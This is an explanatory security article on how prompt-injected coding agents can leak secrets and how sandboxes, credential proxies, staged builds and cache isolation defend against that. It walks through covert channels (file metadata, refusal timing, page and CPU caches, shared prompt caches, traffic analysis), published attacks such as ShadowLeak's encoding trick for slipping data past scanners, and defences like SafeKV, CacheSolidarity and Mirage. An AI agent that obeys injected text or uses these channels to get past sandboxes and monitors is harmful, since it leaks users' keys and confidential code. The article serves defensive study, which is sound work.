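Even a permitted download can leak data through the address it requests, so the rules should also limit paths to known patterns and remove anything extra. A permitted upload can leak data through its content. For example, if Ana's repository is public, the agent can leak a secret by pushing it there. The rules also take work to maintain, since a website can change its paths at any time.

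### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Like Airlock, the web version of Claude Code keeps the real access token away from the agent, so the agent can't leak it. The Git program in the sandbox has only a limited credential made for this purpose. Anthropic's proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that credential and the Git request, for example to make sure the request pushes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

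The agent can still use the token's permissions for as long as it runs, as with a program that holds SSH keys in memory. The token should therefore have narrow permissions. Anthropic's deployment guide lists permissive credentials for approved domains as a security consideration.

Credential separation can also help prevent leaks through approved destinations, but only if the proxy removes any credentials that come from inside the sandbox. Otherwise, the injected script could use a token for the attacker's GitHub account to upload Ana's code there. If the proxy always substitutes Ana's token, uploads can go only where her account has write access. The same applies to the model provider, where the attacker may also have an account. The provider's address has to be on the allowlist when the whole harness runs inside the sandbox.

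The operator also has to check that the sandbox has no other source of credentials. Unit 42 found that code in AgentCore could get the credentials for its role from an internal address on the virtual machine. AWS has since tightened access to that address, but the change mainly protects agents whose web-facing software has a flaw. Code already running inside the Code Interpreter can still request the credentials, so the main protection there is a role with few permissions.

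### One service instance for each customer

If every account had its own package service, no account could read a note left by another. This is a cleaner solution than trying to find and disable every feature that lets users write something, because a package service has many features and its next version may add more. Separate services would cost more to run, and accounts could no longer share stored copies of packages.

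The boundary may need to be narrower than an account. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes an earlier flaw that let a customised version of ChatGPT made by a stranger read files the user had given to another version, because all the versions one person used shared a single container. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. Ana would have a similar problem if an agent working on the poisoned repository shared a service with one working on her employer's code. Using a new instance for each session prevents this if the operator deletes the instance afterwards.

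### Scanning outgoing traffic

Scanning outgoing traffic, like scanning a tool's output, catches accidental leaks, but a prompt-injected agent can change the secret's form before sending it. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, researchers persuaded the agent to encode the stolen data by presenting the encoding as a security measure. Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent* says this made the data look harmless and that the researchers reported success in every attempt.

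If the agent encrypts the secret, the result looks like random characters. A scanner could block everything that looks random, but it would also block compressed files, images and the identifiers that Git gives to each change. A scanner that searches for text patterns would also have missed billing records in a screenshot.

DNS firewalls can check for unusual lookups, such as many long names under one domain. This should catch someone extracting a whole database, but a single lookup containing Ana's key is hard to detect. An allowlist of domain names is stronger because it does not depend on recognising the leak.

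### Separating secrets from the network

The strongest defence is to split the task so that no stage has both the secret and a network connection. Suppose Ana wants the agent to build her employer's project:

1. One stage downloads the packages. It has a network connection but cannot read the project's code or Ana's files, apart from the list of packages.
2. Another stage builds and tests the project with no network connection, not even name lookups.
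3. Ana reviews the result before anything leaves the machine.

A malicious package may run code during the build, but that code cannot send out the data it reads. Hiding data in a package name or a permitted upload no longer works, because the stage that can make those requests has no secrets.

This holds only if data flows one way, from the download stage to the build stage. If the build stage can write a file that a later download stage reads, that stage can send the contents out. An injected agent that has read the code could also write a secret into the list of packages, so Ana should finalize the list before the agent starts.

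The model is the easiest route to overlook. If one conversation directs both the download and build stages, the build's output enters the model's context, and the model can repeat it in its next download request even if the sandbox around each stage works perfectly. Wang and Zheng's pipelines keep the processes apart, but the agent's designer also has to use a separate conversation for each stage or end all network access once the model has seen confidential data.

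That prevents the agent from fetching a missing package during a build or looking up an error message online, which is a real loss for a coding agent. It doesn't affect Ana's original request, because the agent can summarise a repository she has already downloaded without web tools or a network connection for its commands. The harness still has to send the code to the model's provider, and the summary can still contain whatever the README's author wanted, so Ana should read it before passing it on.

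## What can a confined program learn about files it may not read?

A task can be split so that no stage has both a secret and a network connection, but this doesn't protect the secret if the connected stage can learn it without opening the file. A confined program can query the kernel about a file, time the responses, and measure the traces that other programs' reads leave in memory. If injected code runs in both stages, the copy that can read the secret can use those traces to send it to the connected stage.

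### Existence, size and dates

A Linux program can look up a file's size, owner, permissions and dates without opening it, as long as the program may pass through the directories above it. Some sandboxes that protect a file's contents leave this metadata visible.

*Landlock*, the kernel's documentation of that feature (Salaün, 2026), gives an example ruleset with 17 kinds of file access, such as reading a file, listing a directory and deleting. None of them covers reading metadata, so a sandbox built on these rights leaves metadata access to the ordinary file permissions. A script running under Ana's account could check whether her key exists, how large it is and when it last changed. If the script can't list the directory, it has to guess the file's name, but key files usually have standard names. The agent inside ZTAC's cell can also read file metadata, as Commey notes.

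An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that Ana has an SSH key. A folder named after a client or an unannounced product reveals more, and the dates on her files show when she works.

Programs can also use metadata to pass messages. A build stage with write access to the project can choose a file's size and date, and a later download stage can read both even if it has access only to the file's metadata.

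### "Permission denied" or "no such file"

A confined program can guess the name of a forbidden file and learn from the error message whether it exists. Landlock checks its rules after the kernel has followed the path, so trying to open the file gives "permission denied" if it exists and "no such file" if it doesn't.

| Protection | The secret file exists | It doesn't exist | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
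| Landlock with no rule for the directory | "Permission denied" | "No such file" | Visible |
| Bubblewrap without the directory | "No such file" | "No such file" | Hidden |
| Bubblewrap with an empty file mounted over the secret | An empty file opens | Depends on the harness | That of the empty file |
| A file tool using `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Boundary error | Boundary error | Hidden |

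Leaving a directory out of the process's view is better when the task allows it, because the process then has no files there to query. This doesn't help under Zed's default settings, which mount the whole disk. Covering a single file hides its contents and size but not its name, and a program can usually find the names of covered files in the system's list of mounts.

A file tool that runs outside the sandbox should return the same error message for every path outside the workspace. Symbolic links make this easy to get wrong. Suppose a link in the project points to a guessed path in Ana's home directory. A tool that resolves the link with `realpath` may report one error if the target is missing and another if it is forbidden. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel stops at the boundary before looking up the target, so the error is the same in both cases.

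### How long a refusal takes

A tool that returns the same error for missing and forbidden files can still reveal the difference through its response time. If the tool opens a file before checking whether access is allowed, a missing file fails almost at once, while an existing file takes a little longer because the kernel loads its metadata and the tool inspects it. If the tool also reads the contents before refusing, for example to scan them for secrets, a large file takes longer than a small one.

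Timings of permitted reads suggest how large the differences can be. *Eviction Notice* (Neela, Juffinger and colleagues, February 2026) reports that a 4-kilobyte read on a desktop computer took 0.86 microseconds if the data was already in memory and 46.66 microseconds if it had to come from disk. A slow refusal may therefore also mean that no other program has read the file recently.

The model is bad at timing tool calls because seconds pass between them, although some harnesses report how long each call took. A script can time calls much better if it can call the tool itself, as code in ZTAC's cell can call the broker through its socket.

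Response times vary, so the script has to repeat its request and average the times. Suppose a refusal takes d longer on average when the file exists, and response times have standard deviation σ. The script then needs roughly 16σ²/d² requests to tell the two cases apart with about 2% errors. If, for illustration, d is 20 microseconds and σ is 500 microseconds, that is 10,000 requests, or 50 seconds at the 200 small reads a second that ZTAC's broker can handle. Commey puts side and covert channels out of scope, so his attack results don't bear on this question.

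Adding random delays raises σ, so the attacker needs more requests. A better defense is to refuse a path before touching the file whenever the path alone is enough to decide. For other refusals, the tool can respond at a fixed time after the request, chosen to be longer than its slowest check.

### The page cache

Reading from memory is much faster than reading from disk, so the kernel keeps recently used file contents in memory, in 4-kilobyte blocks called pages. All processes share this page cache. Two sandboxes that use the same system library normally share one copy of it in memory, even if each has its own view of the file system. If a page of that library is in memory, some process has probably read it recently.

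Gruss, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Page Cache Attacks*, used this to monitor other programs:

1. The attacker picks a page of a shared file that the victim program needs only for a certain event, such as handling a keystroke.
2. The attacker forces that page out of memory.
3. The attacker keeps checking whether the page is back. When it is, the event has happened.

On Linux, the attacker needs permission to read a file in order to watch it, so a script that can't open Ana's key can't watch it either. Windows doesn't require this permission. The attacker learns how other programs behave. Gruss and colleagues recorded the timing of keystrokes in a password window. They also detected when such a window opened, which would let an attacker cover it with a fake one. In another test, they narrowed a temporary password from a web application to about 4,000 candidates, and the right one was among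 them in 85% of runs.

The page cache can also serve as a covert channel. The sender reads some pages of a large shared file and skips others, and the receiver checks which pages are in memory. Gruss and colleagues ran the two programs in separate sandboxes made with Firejail, a Linux tool. The sandboxes blocked network traffic and outgoing messages between processes and allowed only file reading. Data still passed at about 7 kilobytes per second on average, as fast as without the sandboxes. At that rate, sending Ana's 32-byte key would take about 5 milliseconds. On two Windows machines the averages were 100 and 273 kilobytes per second.

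In another version that was tested, the receiver is on a different computer. If the sender's machine runs a public web server, the sender can load pages of the published files into memory, and the receiver can time its downloads to find out which pages were there. The sender needs no network access.

This matters for the staged build because pages stay in memory after the program that loaded them has ended. A build stage could leave a message there for a later download stage without writing to any file, and ending every process between stages wouldn't erase it.

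### Why the 2019 fix did not last

In 2019, Linux restricted `mincore`, the system call Gruss and colleagues had used to check which pages were in memory. Neela and colleagues found several ways around the restriction. One was `cachestat`, a newer call that reported much the same information until the kernel's developers limited it in February 2025. Others were to time an ordinary read, or to time a call that drops a page from memory, which takes longer if the page was there.

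That last call also removed the main obstacle to the earlier attacks. Gruss and colleagues needed about 150 milliseconds to force a page out on Linux, which limited them to 6.7 measurements a second. The call drops a page in about a microsecond. The fastest covert channel in the new work reached 37.7 kilobytes per second on the main test machine, more than five times the 2019 rate.

Docker's default settings block `cachestat`, but they don't stop a container from timing its own reads. Neela and colleagues had one container time reads of a library that command shells use, and it detected all five times another container started a shell. In a test outside containers, they identified which of about 100 popular websites Firefox was loading, scoring 90.5% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The classifier chose from sites it already had recordings of, so it would probably do worse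 on real browsing.

Neela and colleagues conclude that fixing individual calls is not enough. Any program that can read a shared file can time the read, and a sandbox must let its programs read the libraries they need. A designer can give each sandbox its own copies of those files, which uses more disk space and memory. The files must actually be copied, because a mount or a hard link would still use the same pages in memory.

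### Recovering a local model's conversation

Processors have their own caches, which are much smaller and faster than main memory and hold data in units of 64 bytes on common PCs. Programs running on the same processor share at least part of them. An attacker can remove a piece of a shared file from the cache, wait, and time how long that piece takes to load again. A fast load means another program used it in the meantime.

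Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used this to recover the text of conversations with language models running on the user's own computer. Such a model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its file contains a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model looks up the matching row for every token it reads, and again for every token it writes, because it feeds each one back into itself. The attack goes as follows:

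1. A spy program on the same machine opens the model's file, so that it shares the table in memory with the program running the model.
2. It keeps timing one location in each row. A fast load reveals that the model has just used that token.
3. The model writes one token at a time, so the order of the fast loads gives the order of the answer. The spy misses some tokens and detects others that weren't there. A second language model, trained on simulated data, repairs the text by using the steady rhythm of the real tokens.
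4. The model looks up its input tokens almost all at once, so their order is lost. Another trained model rebuilds the question from the unordered tokens and the recovered answer.

The spy program never contacts the model it monitors and needs no administrator rights. Gao and colleagues tested it against five models on five sets of questions.

| Measure | Model's answers | User's inputs |
|---|---|---|
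| Similarity to the real text, character by character | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Similarity in meaning, from a language model's scoring | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Texts that passed the threshold for a successful attack | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The results for answers are strong, but those for inputs need more care because the typical input was only about 24 tokens long. When inputs averaged 180 to 209 tokens, character-level similarity fell to 32–34%. The threshold for success is also generous. Gao and colleagues set it by asking 100 people whether recovered sentences captured the private content of the originals. In a separate test, the question-rebuilding model passed that threshold 95.8% of the time using only the recovered answer, with no cache data about the question. A high score can therefore mean that the spy has learned only the topic, which is bad for someone asking about a medical problem but would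 not expose an exact password. The attack did recover some unusual strings intact.

The attack also requires that the spy can open the model file or that the operating system merges identical memory pages. The spy needs the processor instruction that removes data from the cache, and the table lookup has to happen on the main processor, which is common even when a graphics card does the rest of the work. The tests used Intel desktop processors of the 12th to 14th generations. All ten programs for running models that Gao and colleagues tried were vulnerable when the model ran on the main processor. Nine were still vulnerable with a graphics card, and the tenth was not because it did its lookups on the card.

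Suppose Ana uses a local model for confidential email because she doesn't want the text to leave her computer, and runs a coding agent on the same machine. Under the default settings of Claude Code or Zed, the agent's scripts could open the model file too. Hiding that file from the sandbox removes the main route for leaking her email with almost no disruption, since a build doesn't need the file. Gao and colleagues recommend limiting which programs may share the file's memory. They also considered loading a private copy of the model for each program. In their tests, this made loading 17% slower and used nearly a third more memory when two or more copies of the model were running. It also doesn't help if the system merges identical memory pages.

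### Virtual machines and separate hardware

A virtual machine has its own kernel and therefore its own page cache, so a program inside can't ask the host's kernel which pages are in memory. But Gruss and colleagues point out that the host may keep the contents of a virtual machine's disk in its own page cache, depending on the configuration. If two virtual machines start from the same disk image, a program in one might be able to time disk reads to find out which parts of the image the other has used.

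Hosts can also save memory by merging identical pages from different virtual machines. The first published attack on this feature detected which programs were running in a neighbouring virtual machine. According to Gruss and colleagues, operators now mostly turn it off or limit it to virtual machines within one security domain.

Virtual machines on the same processor still share its caches. Without a shared file or merged pages, an attacker must use a cruder method that reveals only which group of cache locations the victim touched. Gao and colleagues explain that each group would correspond to many rows of the token table, leaving many possible sentences. They leave this problem to future work, so a virtual machine makes their attack much harder but doesn't rule it out. Some Intel processors, mostly server models, can divide a cache between programs.

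Separate computers share neither kind of cache, so information can leak between them only through services that both contact, such as a package store or the company that runs the model. A company that runs agents for customers who don't trust each other may find separate hardware worth the price for its most sensitive work. Ana can get much of the benefit by not running an untrusted project's agent while her local model is handling confidential text.

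### How many noisy signals does a key take?

Suppose a covert channel gives the receiver one yes-or-no signal at a time and each signal is wrong 10% of the time. Information theory sets a limit on how much such a channel can carry. If p is the error rate, each signal carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.47, so each signal carries up to 0.53 bits. A 256-bit key therefore needs at least 256 / 0.53, or about 480 signals, compared with 256 on a perfect channel. If the sender simply repeats each bit seven times and the receiver takes the majority, sending the key takes 1,792 signals and leaves fewer than one wrong bit on average. The attacker can find any wrong bit by testing candidate keys against Ana's public key.

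Neela and colleagues use the same formula for their own channels, but one of their results looks wrong. They report a raw speed of 34.6 kilobytes per second, an error rate of 1.8% and a capacity of 33.9 kilobytes per second. The formula gives about 30 for those inputs, and 33.9 fits an error rate of 0.18%. At either capacity, the channel could carry Ana's key in about a millisecond.

The harness can limit how often the sender can signal. The table shows how long the theoretical minimum takes at three signaling rates, assuming a 10% error rate.

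| Rate limit | 256-bit key | 1 megabyte of source code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 signals per second | Half a second | 4 hours |
| 1 signal per second | 8 minutes | 6 months |
| 1 signal per minute | 8 hours | 29 years |

Rate limits protect a secret that expires better than a long-lived one such as Ana's SSH key. If an access token with 256 random bits lasts an hour and the channel carries one signal per minute, the attacker gets at most 32 bits before the token expires and can't guess the other 224. A fact with only two possible values, such as whether a certain client's folder exists, leaks in one or two signals however slow the channel is.

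The harness can cap only events it can count, such as tool calls, refused requests and web requests. It isn't involved when a script reads from memory, so it can't count those reads. Taking away a precise clock wouldn't stop the page cache channels either, because they don't need one. To prevent leaks through caches, the designer has to avoid sharing the files, the memory or the machine.

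## What do shared prompt caches reveal about other users' prompts?

Hiding a file from other programs on Ana's machine doesn't protect the copy that her agent sends to the model's provider. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, including the README, the source files the agent has opened and the output of the programs it has run. Many providers store the results of processing that text in a prompt cache so that they can answer the next request faster. The cache is outside Ana's sandbox, so her file rules don't apply to it.

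The cache holds numbers computed from a prompt rather than the text itself, but someone who can read those numbers may be able to reconstruct the prompt. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes a defence against this. Other customers normally can't read the cache and can only time the provider's answers to their own requests. Those timings may be enough to find out whether someone else recently sent the same text.

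### Why a cached prompt gets a faster answer

A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. With prompt caching, the server keeps the keys and values after answering. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses their keys and values and processes only the rest of the prompt.

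Reuse works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. For the same reason, one different token prevents reuse of everything after it. The serving program vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so matches end at block boundaries. SGLang, another serving program, can match prompts in smaller units.

The saving shortens the *time to first token*, the delay before the answer begins, which an attacker can measure by requesting a one-token answer. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured 149.6 milliseconds when a prompt's first 2,119 tokens were not cached and 32.8 milliseconds when they were. Addagada considers agents and code assistants among the more serious cases. Their prompts are long, which makes the difference easy to measure, and the repeated text may be confidential source code.

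### How many measurements a guess takes

Addagada's figures come from the server's counters, so they exclude network delays. Suppose an attacker's measurements vary with a standard deviation σ of 50 milliseconds, a value chosen only for illustration. The number of measurements needed is given by the earlier formula for timing refused file requests, 16σ²/d², where d is now the time a cache hit saves. The table assumes that this saving is proportional to the length of the matching text.

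| Length of the text being tested | Time saved by a hit | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,119 tokens | 117 ms | 3 |
| 200 tokens | 11 ms | 330 |
| 16 tokens | 0.9 ms | 51,000 |

Testing for a long document is therefore easy, while recovering a text a few words at a time is much harder.

Repeating a measurement is also hard, because the attacker's first request puts the guess in the cache, and later requests are fast whether or not anyone else sent that text. The attacker can wait for the entry to expire or flood the cache to push it out, but the victim's copy disappears too. This is easier to overcome when the victim is an agent rather than a person, because an agent resends its whole conversation at each step, which puts the text back in the cache.

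Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing difference grew with the size of the model and the length of the matching text, and shrank on faster graphics processors. Queueing delays on a busy server hid it almost completely, but this does little to protect Ana because an attacker can try again at a quieter time.

### What the attacker must already know

Addagada separates attacks by how much of the text the attacker can supply:

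- *Confirming a known text.* The attacker has a document and wants to know whether someone recently sent it. This takes one guess.
- *Filling in a field.* The attacker knows the form but not, say, the eight-digit account number in it. There are at most 100 million possibilities, and fewer if the attacker knows the first digits.
- *Reconstructing unknown text.* With blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker has to guess all 16 before seeing any effect. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, that allows about 10^83 combinations. If the cache can match single tokens, the attacker can guess them one at a time.

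Ana's private key is a poor target under the 16-token rule because its text is random. An attacker could more realistically confirm that an agent has read a particular contract or source file. The attacker must also reproduce everything before that file in the prompt, including the harness's standing instructions and Ana's message. If the harness puts her directory's path or the date near the beginning, the attacker must get those right too.

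Published attacks have succeeded mainly on servers that the researchers controlled. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reported results. PromptPeek recovered whole prompts with 95% success, using 148 to 306 requests per token, and Early Bird had 89% success with about 113 requests per token. A third attack, InputSnatch, exploits prompts that follow a known form. According to Addagada, it recovered the disease in 62% of medical prompts but the description of symptoms in only 13.5%.

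In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reran two of these attacks and a newer one, OptiLeak, on their own servers. In OptiLeak, the attacker submits many guesses at once and watches the order of the replies, because some servers prioritize requests that match more of the cache. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within 10,000 guesses.

| Attack and target | 1.8-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
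|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird: one token from 467 candidates | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| InputSnatch: a name and a medical condition, each from 500 candidates | 0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
| OptiLeak: one sensitive token | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that simulated attacks of this kind threaten real users. They point out that the Early Bird experiments had no network delay, used knowledge of the likely prompts and cleared the cache between measurements. They say the Early Bird attack needs over 200 measurements per token, about twice Chu and colleagues' figure. Their own attempts to extract prompts from live services failed because they could not reliably detect when one more token was cached, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. They do not rule out extraction, and they expect it to be easier when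 the attacker knows the form of the prompt.

### The first audit of live services

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens. A second, playing the attacker, then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens, and the researchers measured how long the first token of the response took. They collected 250 of these times and 250 for new random prompts, then tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. They used a new prompt for each measurement so that the attacker's own earlier requests could not have put it in the cache.

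Timing tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. The OpenAI model was one that converts text into numerical representations, not a chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. The tests did not detect caching at DeepSeek, although its responses showed that it was using a cache.

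The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI now limits sharing to users in the same organisation, and that Anthropic limits it to a subdivision of an organisation. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also keep customers' caches separate. The open-source vLLM shares its cache among all users by default, but it gained an option to separate them after a public vulnerability report in 2025.

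The audit didn't recover anyone's private text, because the researchers chose the victim's prompts themselves. They demonstrated something closer to a covert channel, in which one account deliberately fills the cache and another detects it. A prompt-injected agent could leak Ana's key the same way if its account and the attacker's share a cache. A script that can call the model provider could send an agreed long prompt for each bit that is 1 and nothing for each 0, and the attacker would then test which prompts are in the cache. Using several prompts for each bit would replace the repeated measurements that a normal attacker cannot easily make. At the prices Gu and colleagues paid, sending a 256-bit key this way would probably cost less than a dollar.

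### Gateways and CacheProbe

Customers can end up sharing a cache again if they reach the provider through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which gives its users access to models from many providers. By default, OpenRouter logs in to each provider with its own credentials, so a provider that separates caches by organisation treats all of OpenRouter's users as one organisation.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025, using 250 pairs of measurements for each arrangement. The prompts were again random, and both accounts belonged to the researcher. The table shows whether one account could detect text that the other had sent.

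| How the two accounts connected | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the provider | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Through OpenRouter's own credentials | **Detected** | **Detected** | **Detected** in 4.8% of requests |
| Through OpenRouter, each with its own provider credentials | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Only the Fireworks result came from timing. On Groq and OpenAI, the sharing showed up in a response field that gives the number of tokens taken from the cache, so an attacker on such a service needs no statistics to detect it. Groq's field showed a cache hit every time, although the timing difference did not reach Fahey's strict threshold.

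The OpenAI result is weaker. Fahey's rule was to count this field as evidence only if more than half of the requests showed a hit, and only 4.8% did. Still, two random 4,096-token prompts would never share a long beginning by accident, so even a few hits mean the accounts were sharing a cache.

Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation, and the paper does not report a fix. If Ana's agent uses a gateway, she can give the gateway her own provider credentials, which restored the separation in all three cases, though she would lose some of the gateway's convenience and pricing benefits. A better long-term fix would be for the gateway to send the provider an identifier for each user, and for the provider to keep a separate cache for each one.

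### A separate cache for each user

The simplest defence is to let users reuse only their own cached prompts. The server can compute the labels of stored blocks using a secret value for each user, called a salt. Identical text from two users then gets different labels, so neither can reuse the other's entries. This removes the timing difference, however many guesses an attacker makes.

Giving users separate caches slows responses more when their prompts have more text in common. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching because long matches between users should be rare. In tests where users shared much of their text, Chu and colleagues found that the first token took 2% to 9% longer with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8% to 39% longer with a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang, also testing with much shared text, found an increase of about 45%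 with a 14-billion-parameter model.

A coding agent should lose less, because most of what it sends repeats its own earlier steps, which are still in Ana's cache. The text it shares with other users is mainly the harness's standing instructions and tool descriptions. Addagada proposes applying the salt only after that shared beginning. He estimates, without having measured it, that this keeps 93% of the benefit for 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones. This approach leaves the shared instructions unprotected, which matters if a company considers them secret.

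A cache shared across an organisation still lets colleagues test guesses about one another's prompts. It also weakens the staged build, in which the stage with a network connection has no secrets. If that stage can call the model through Ana's account, it may be able to detect what the stage with secrets has sent. Tasks that must stay isolated should therefore each use a different salt.

### Sharing only some of the text

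Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, which keeps each new cache block private until a background check finds nothing sensitive in it. The check first looks for patterns such as email addresses, then uses a small language model, and passes uncertain cases to the main model. SafeKV also monitors blocks for unusual patterns of reuse and can make them private again. In more than 94% of attempts in their tests, the attacker could not reliably tell a cache hit from a miss. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV cut the added delay by up to 41% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times.

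The protection depends on recognising sensitive text. The categories in Chu and colleagues' paper are mostly personal information, such as names, bank details and device numbers. Ana's employer's source code might contain none of these and still be confidential. *From Models to Services* notes that nobody has tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. The description of the monitor is also inconsistent, because one passage treats reuse by many users as suspicious, while another treats many hits from few users as the warning sign.

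CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, ignores what the text means and tracks who uses it:

1. The server records which user first created each block.
2. When a second user's prompt matches some of those blocks, the server flags the last one that matched.
3. From then on, only the original owner can reuse the owner's blocks beyond that point.

In the system built by Pennas and colleagues, an attacker who guesses the beginning of a prompt gets one cache hit but can't extend the guess step by step. The system turns this protection off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% less delay than with separate caches.

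The system has two acknowledged gaps. It protects neither the first block of a prompt nor text that the attacker guesses correctly on the first attempt. In four collections of real prompts, only about 3% of the prompts containing secrets were recoverable on the first attempt. That estimate is for an attacker who uses a language model to guess hidden details. Someone who already has a contract and wants to confirm that an agent has read it will succeed on the first attempt.

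### Hiding the difference in time

Yan and Zhang's Mirage lets everyone share the cache but delays some answers so that a hit looks like a miss. It works on prompts that the operator has marked as sensitive:

1. Mirage counts how many different continuations each user tries after the same beginning.
2. By default, it answers the first one at normal speed.
3. When the user quickly tries a second, it delays the answers to that user's further requests with the same beginning. The first token then arrives about as late as a slow miss, at roughly the 97th percentile of recent ones.
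4. It delays the rest of each answer by the same amount, so the tokens don't arrive in a burst. It also shuffles the order of replies to guesses sent together, which defeats OptiLeak.

The graphics processor still skips the repeated work, so the delay doesn't reduce the number of users the server can handle. At high load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did. An ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds, the same as without protection, and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. The success rates of all three attacks in the earlier table fell to 0.4% or less.

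Yan and Zhang call the defence provable, but their proof relies on an assumed value for the remaining difference between cache hits and misses, which they had to estimate by experiment. A classifier separating the two by time to first token scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They convert this to at most 0.06 bits per guess, or about 17 guesses per bit. Their tests with the timing of later tokens reached 0.63 on the largest model, though noise in a small test can also raise the score. The same conversion gives about 0.26 bits per guess, or four guesses per bit.

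The free first guess is a bigger concern. Yan and Zhang argue that one guess is almost useless against a secret with many possible values. That is true of a password, but one guess can be enough to tell whether an agent has read a known document. An attacker with many registered accounts also seems to get a free guess from each. An operator can remove the free guess, but then every request for a sensitive prompt takes about 417 milliseconds. If the response reports the number of cached tokens, as Groq's did, delaying the answer does not help.

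### Choosing a defence for an agent's files

SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage all assume an attacker who is an ordinary customer and can only send requests and time the answers. They don't protect against someone who has broken into the provider's servers. Their reported overheads are only roughly comparable because they come from different models and workloads.

| Defence | What still leaks between customers | Cost in speed |
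|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Nothing through the cache, unless a gateway combines its users | First token up to about 45% later in tests with much shared text |
| SafeKV | Text that the detector wrongly considers harmless | Up to 41% less added delay than separate caches |
| CacheSolidarity | The first block, and a correct first guess | Up to 30% less delay than separate caches |
| Mirage | One guess per user, and a small difference in timing | Almost none normally; about 270 ms during an attack |

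Separate caches are the best choice for an agent that reads private files. They are the only defence here that stops an outsider from confirming that another user's prompt contains a known document, and a coding agent loses little by not sharing a cache with strangers. Selective sharing and Mirage make more sense for a service whose users all send the same long public text.

Ana can't change the provider's servers, but her harness can get much the same protection by starting each session's prompt with a long random string. Another customer would have to guess the string to match anything after it. The string stays the same throughout the session, so her agent can still reuse the cache from its own earlier steps. The only extra work is processing the standing instructions again at the start of each new session. The harness must keep the string out of files and logs that an attacker can read,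 and the provider still receives everything the agent sends.

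## What does an agent's encrypted traffic reveal to an observer?

A random string at the start of each prompt stops other customers from testing guesses against Ana's cache. It doesn't protect her from someone who can watch the connection between her computer and the model's provider, such as a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, her internet company, her employer or a government. This observer can't decrypt the traffic, but the size and timing of the packets may reveal what she is asking about, which agent she is using and what kind of task it is doing.

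### What encryption leaves visible

TLS hides the content of a message but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

The observer also learns when each packet (the unit in which networks carry data) travels, in which direction, and to which numeric address. Name lookups are often unencrypted too.

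An observer can't always tell from a connection's destination whether it leads to a model provider. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that many providers share a delivery network with unrelated services, and that some users connect through a relay with an innocuous name. An observer on the network also can't see which program opened a connection. If the model runs on the user's own machine, there is no model traffic to observe.

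### The rhythm of an agent

A chatbot mostly produces a steady stream of text, whereas an agent alternates between the model and its tools. Ana's request to summarise a project might look like this from outside:

| What happens | What the observer can detect |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the conversation to the model | A burst of outgoing data |
| The model plans, then streams its reply | A pause, then many small incoming packets |
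| The agent reads a local file | A gap, then a larger upload than last time |
| The agent fetches a web page | A name lookup and a download from another address |

The third row is an inference from how the agent's loop works, and none of the experiments below tests it. The harness resends the whole conversation at each step, so each upload is larger than the last by roughly the size of the new material. An observer might therefore recognise a public file by its length.

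Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, found that Claude Code's web search and page fetch tools produce different traffic. A web search produces mostly traffic to the model's provider, which runs the search. Fetching a page adds a DNS lookup and a download, because the agent contacts the site directly.

Hosted agents run their tools on the provider's servers, but an observer can still see pauses in the traffic while the tools run. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that image generation, for example, produced a short text, a pause and then a large burst of data.

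### From word lengths to topics

In 2024, Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky published an attack on assistants that sent each token in its own message. The size of each message revealed the length of its token, so an observer could collect a sequence of lengths such as 4, 5, 3, 1, 6. A language model trained for the task then proposed sentences that fit those lengths. They reported that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The attack relied on ordinary language being predictable, so it would not recover a random string such as Ana's key.

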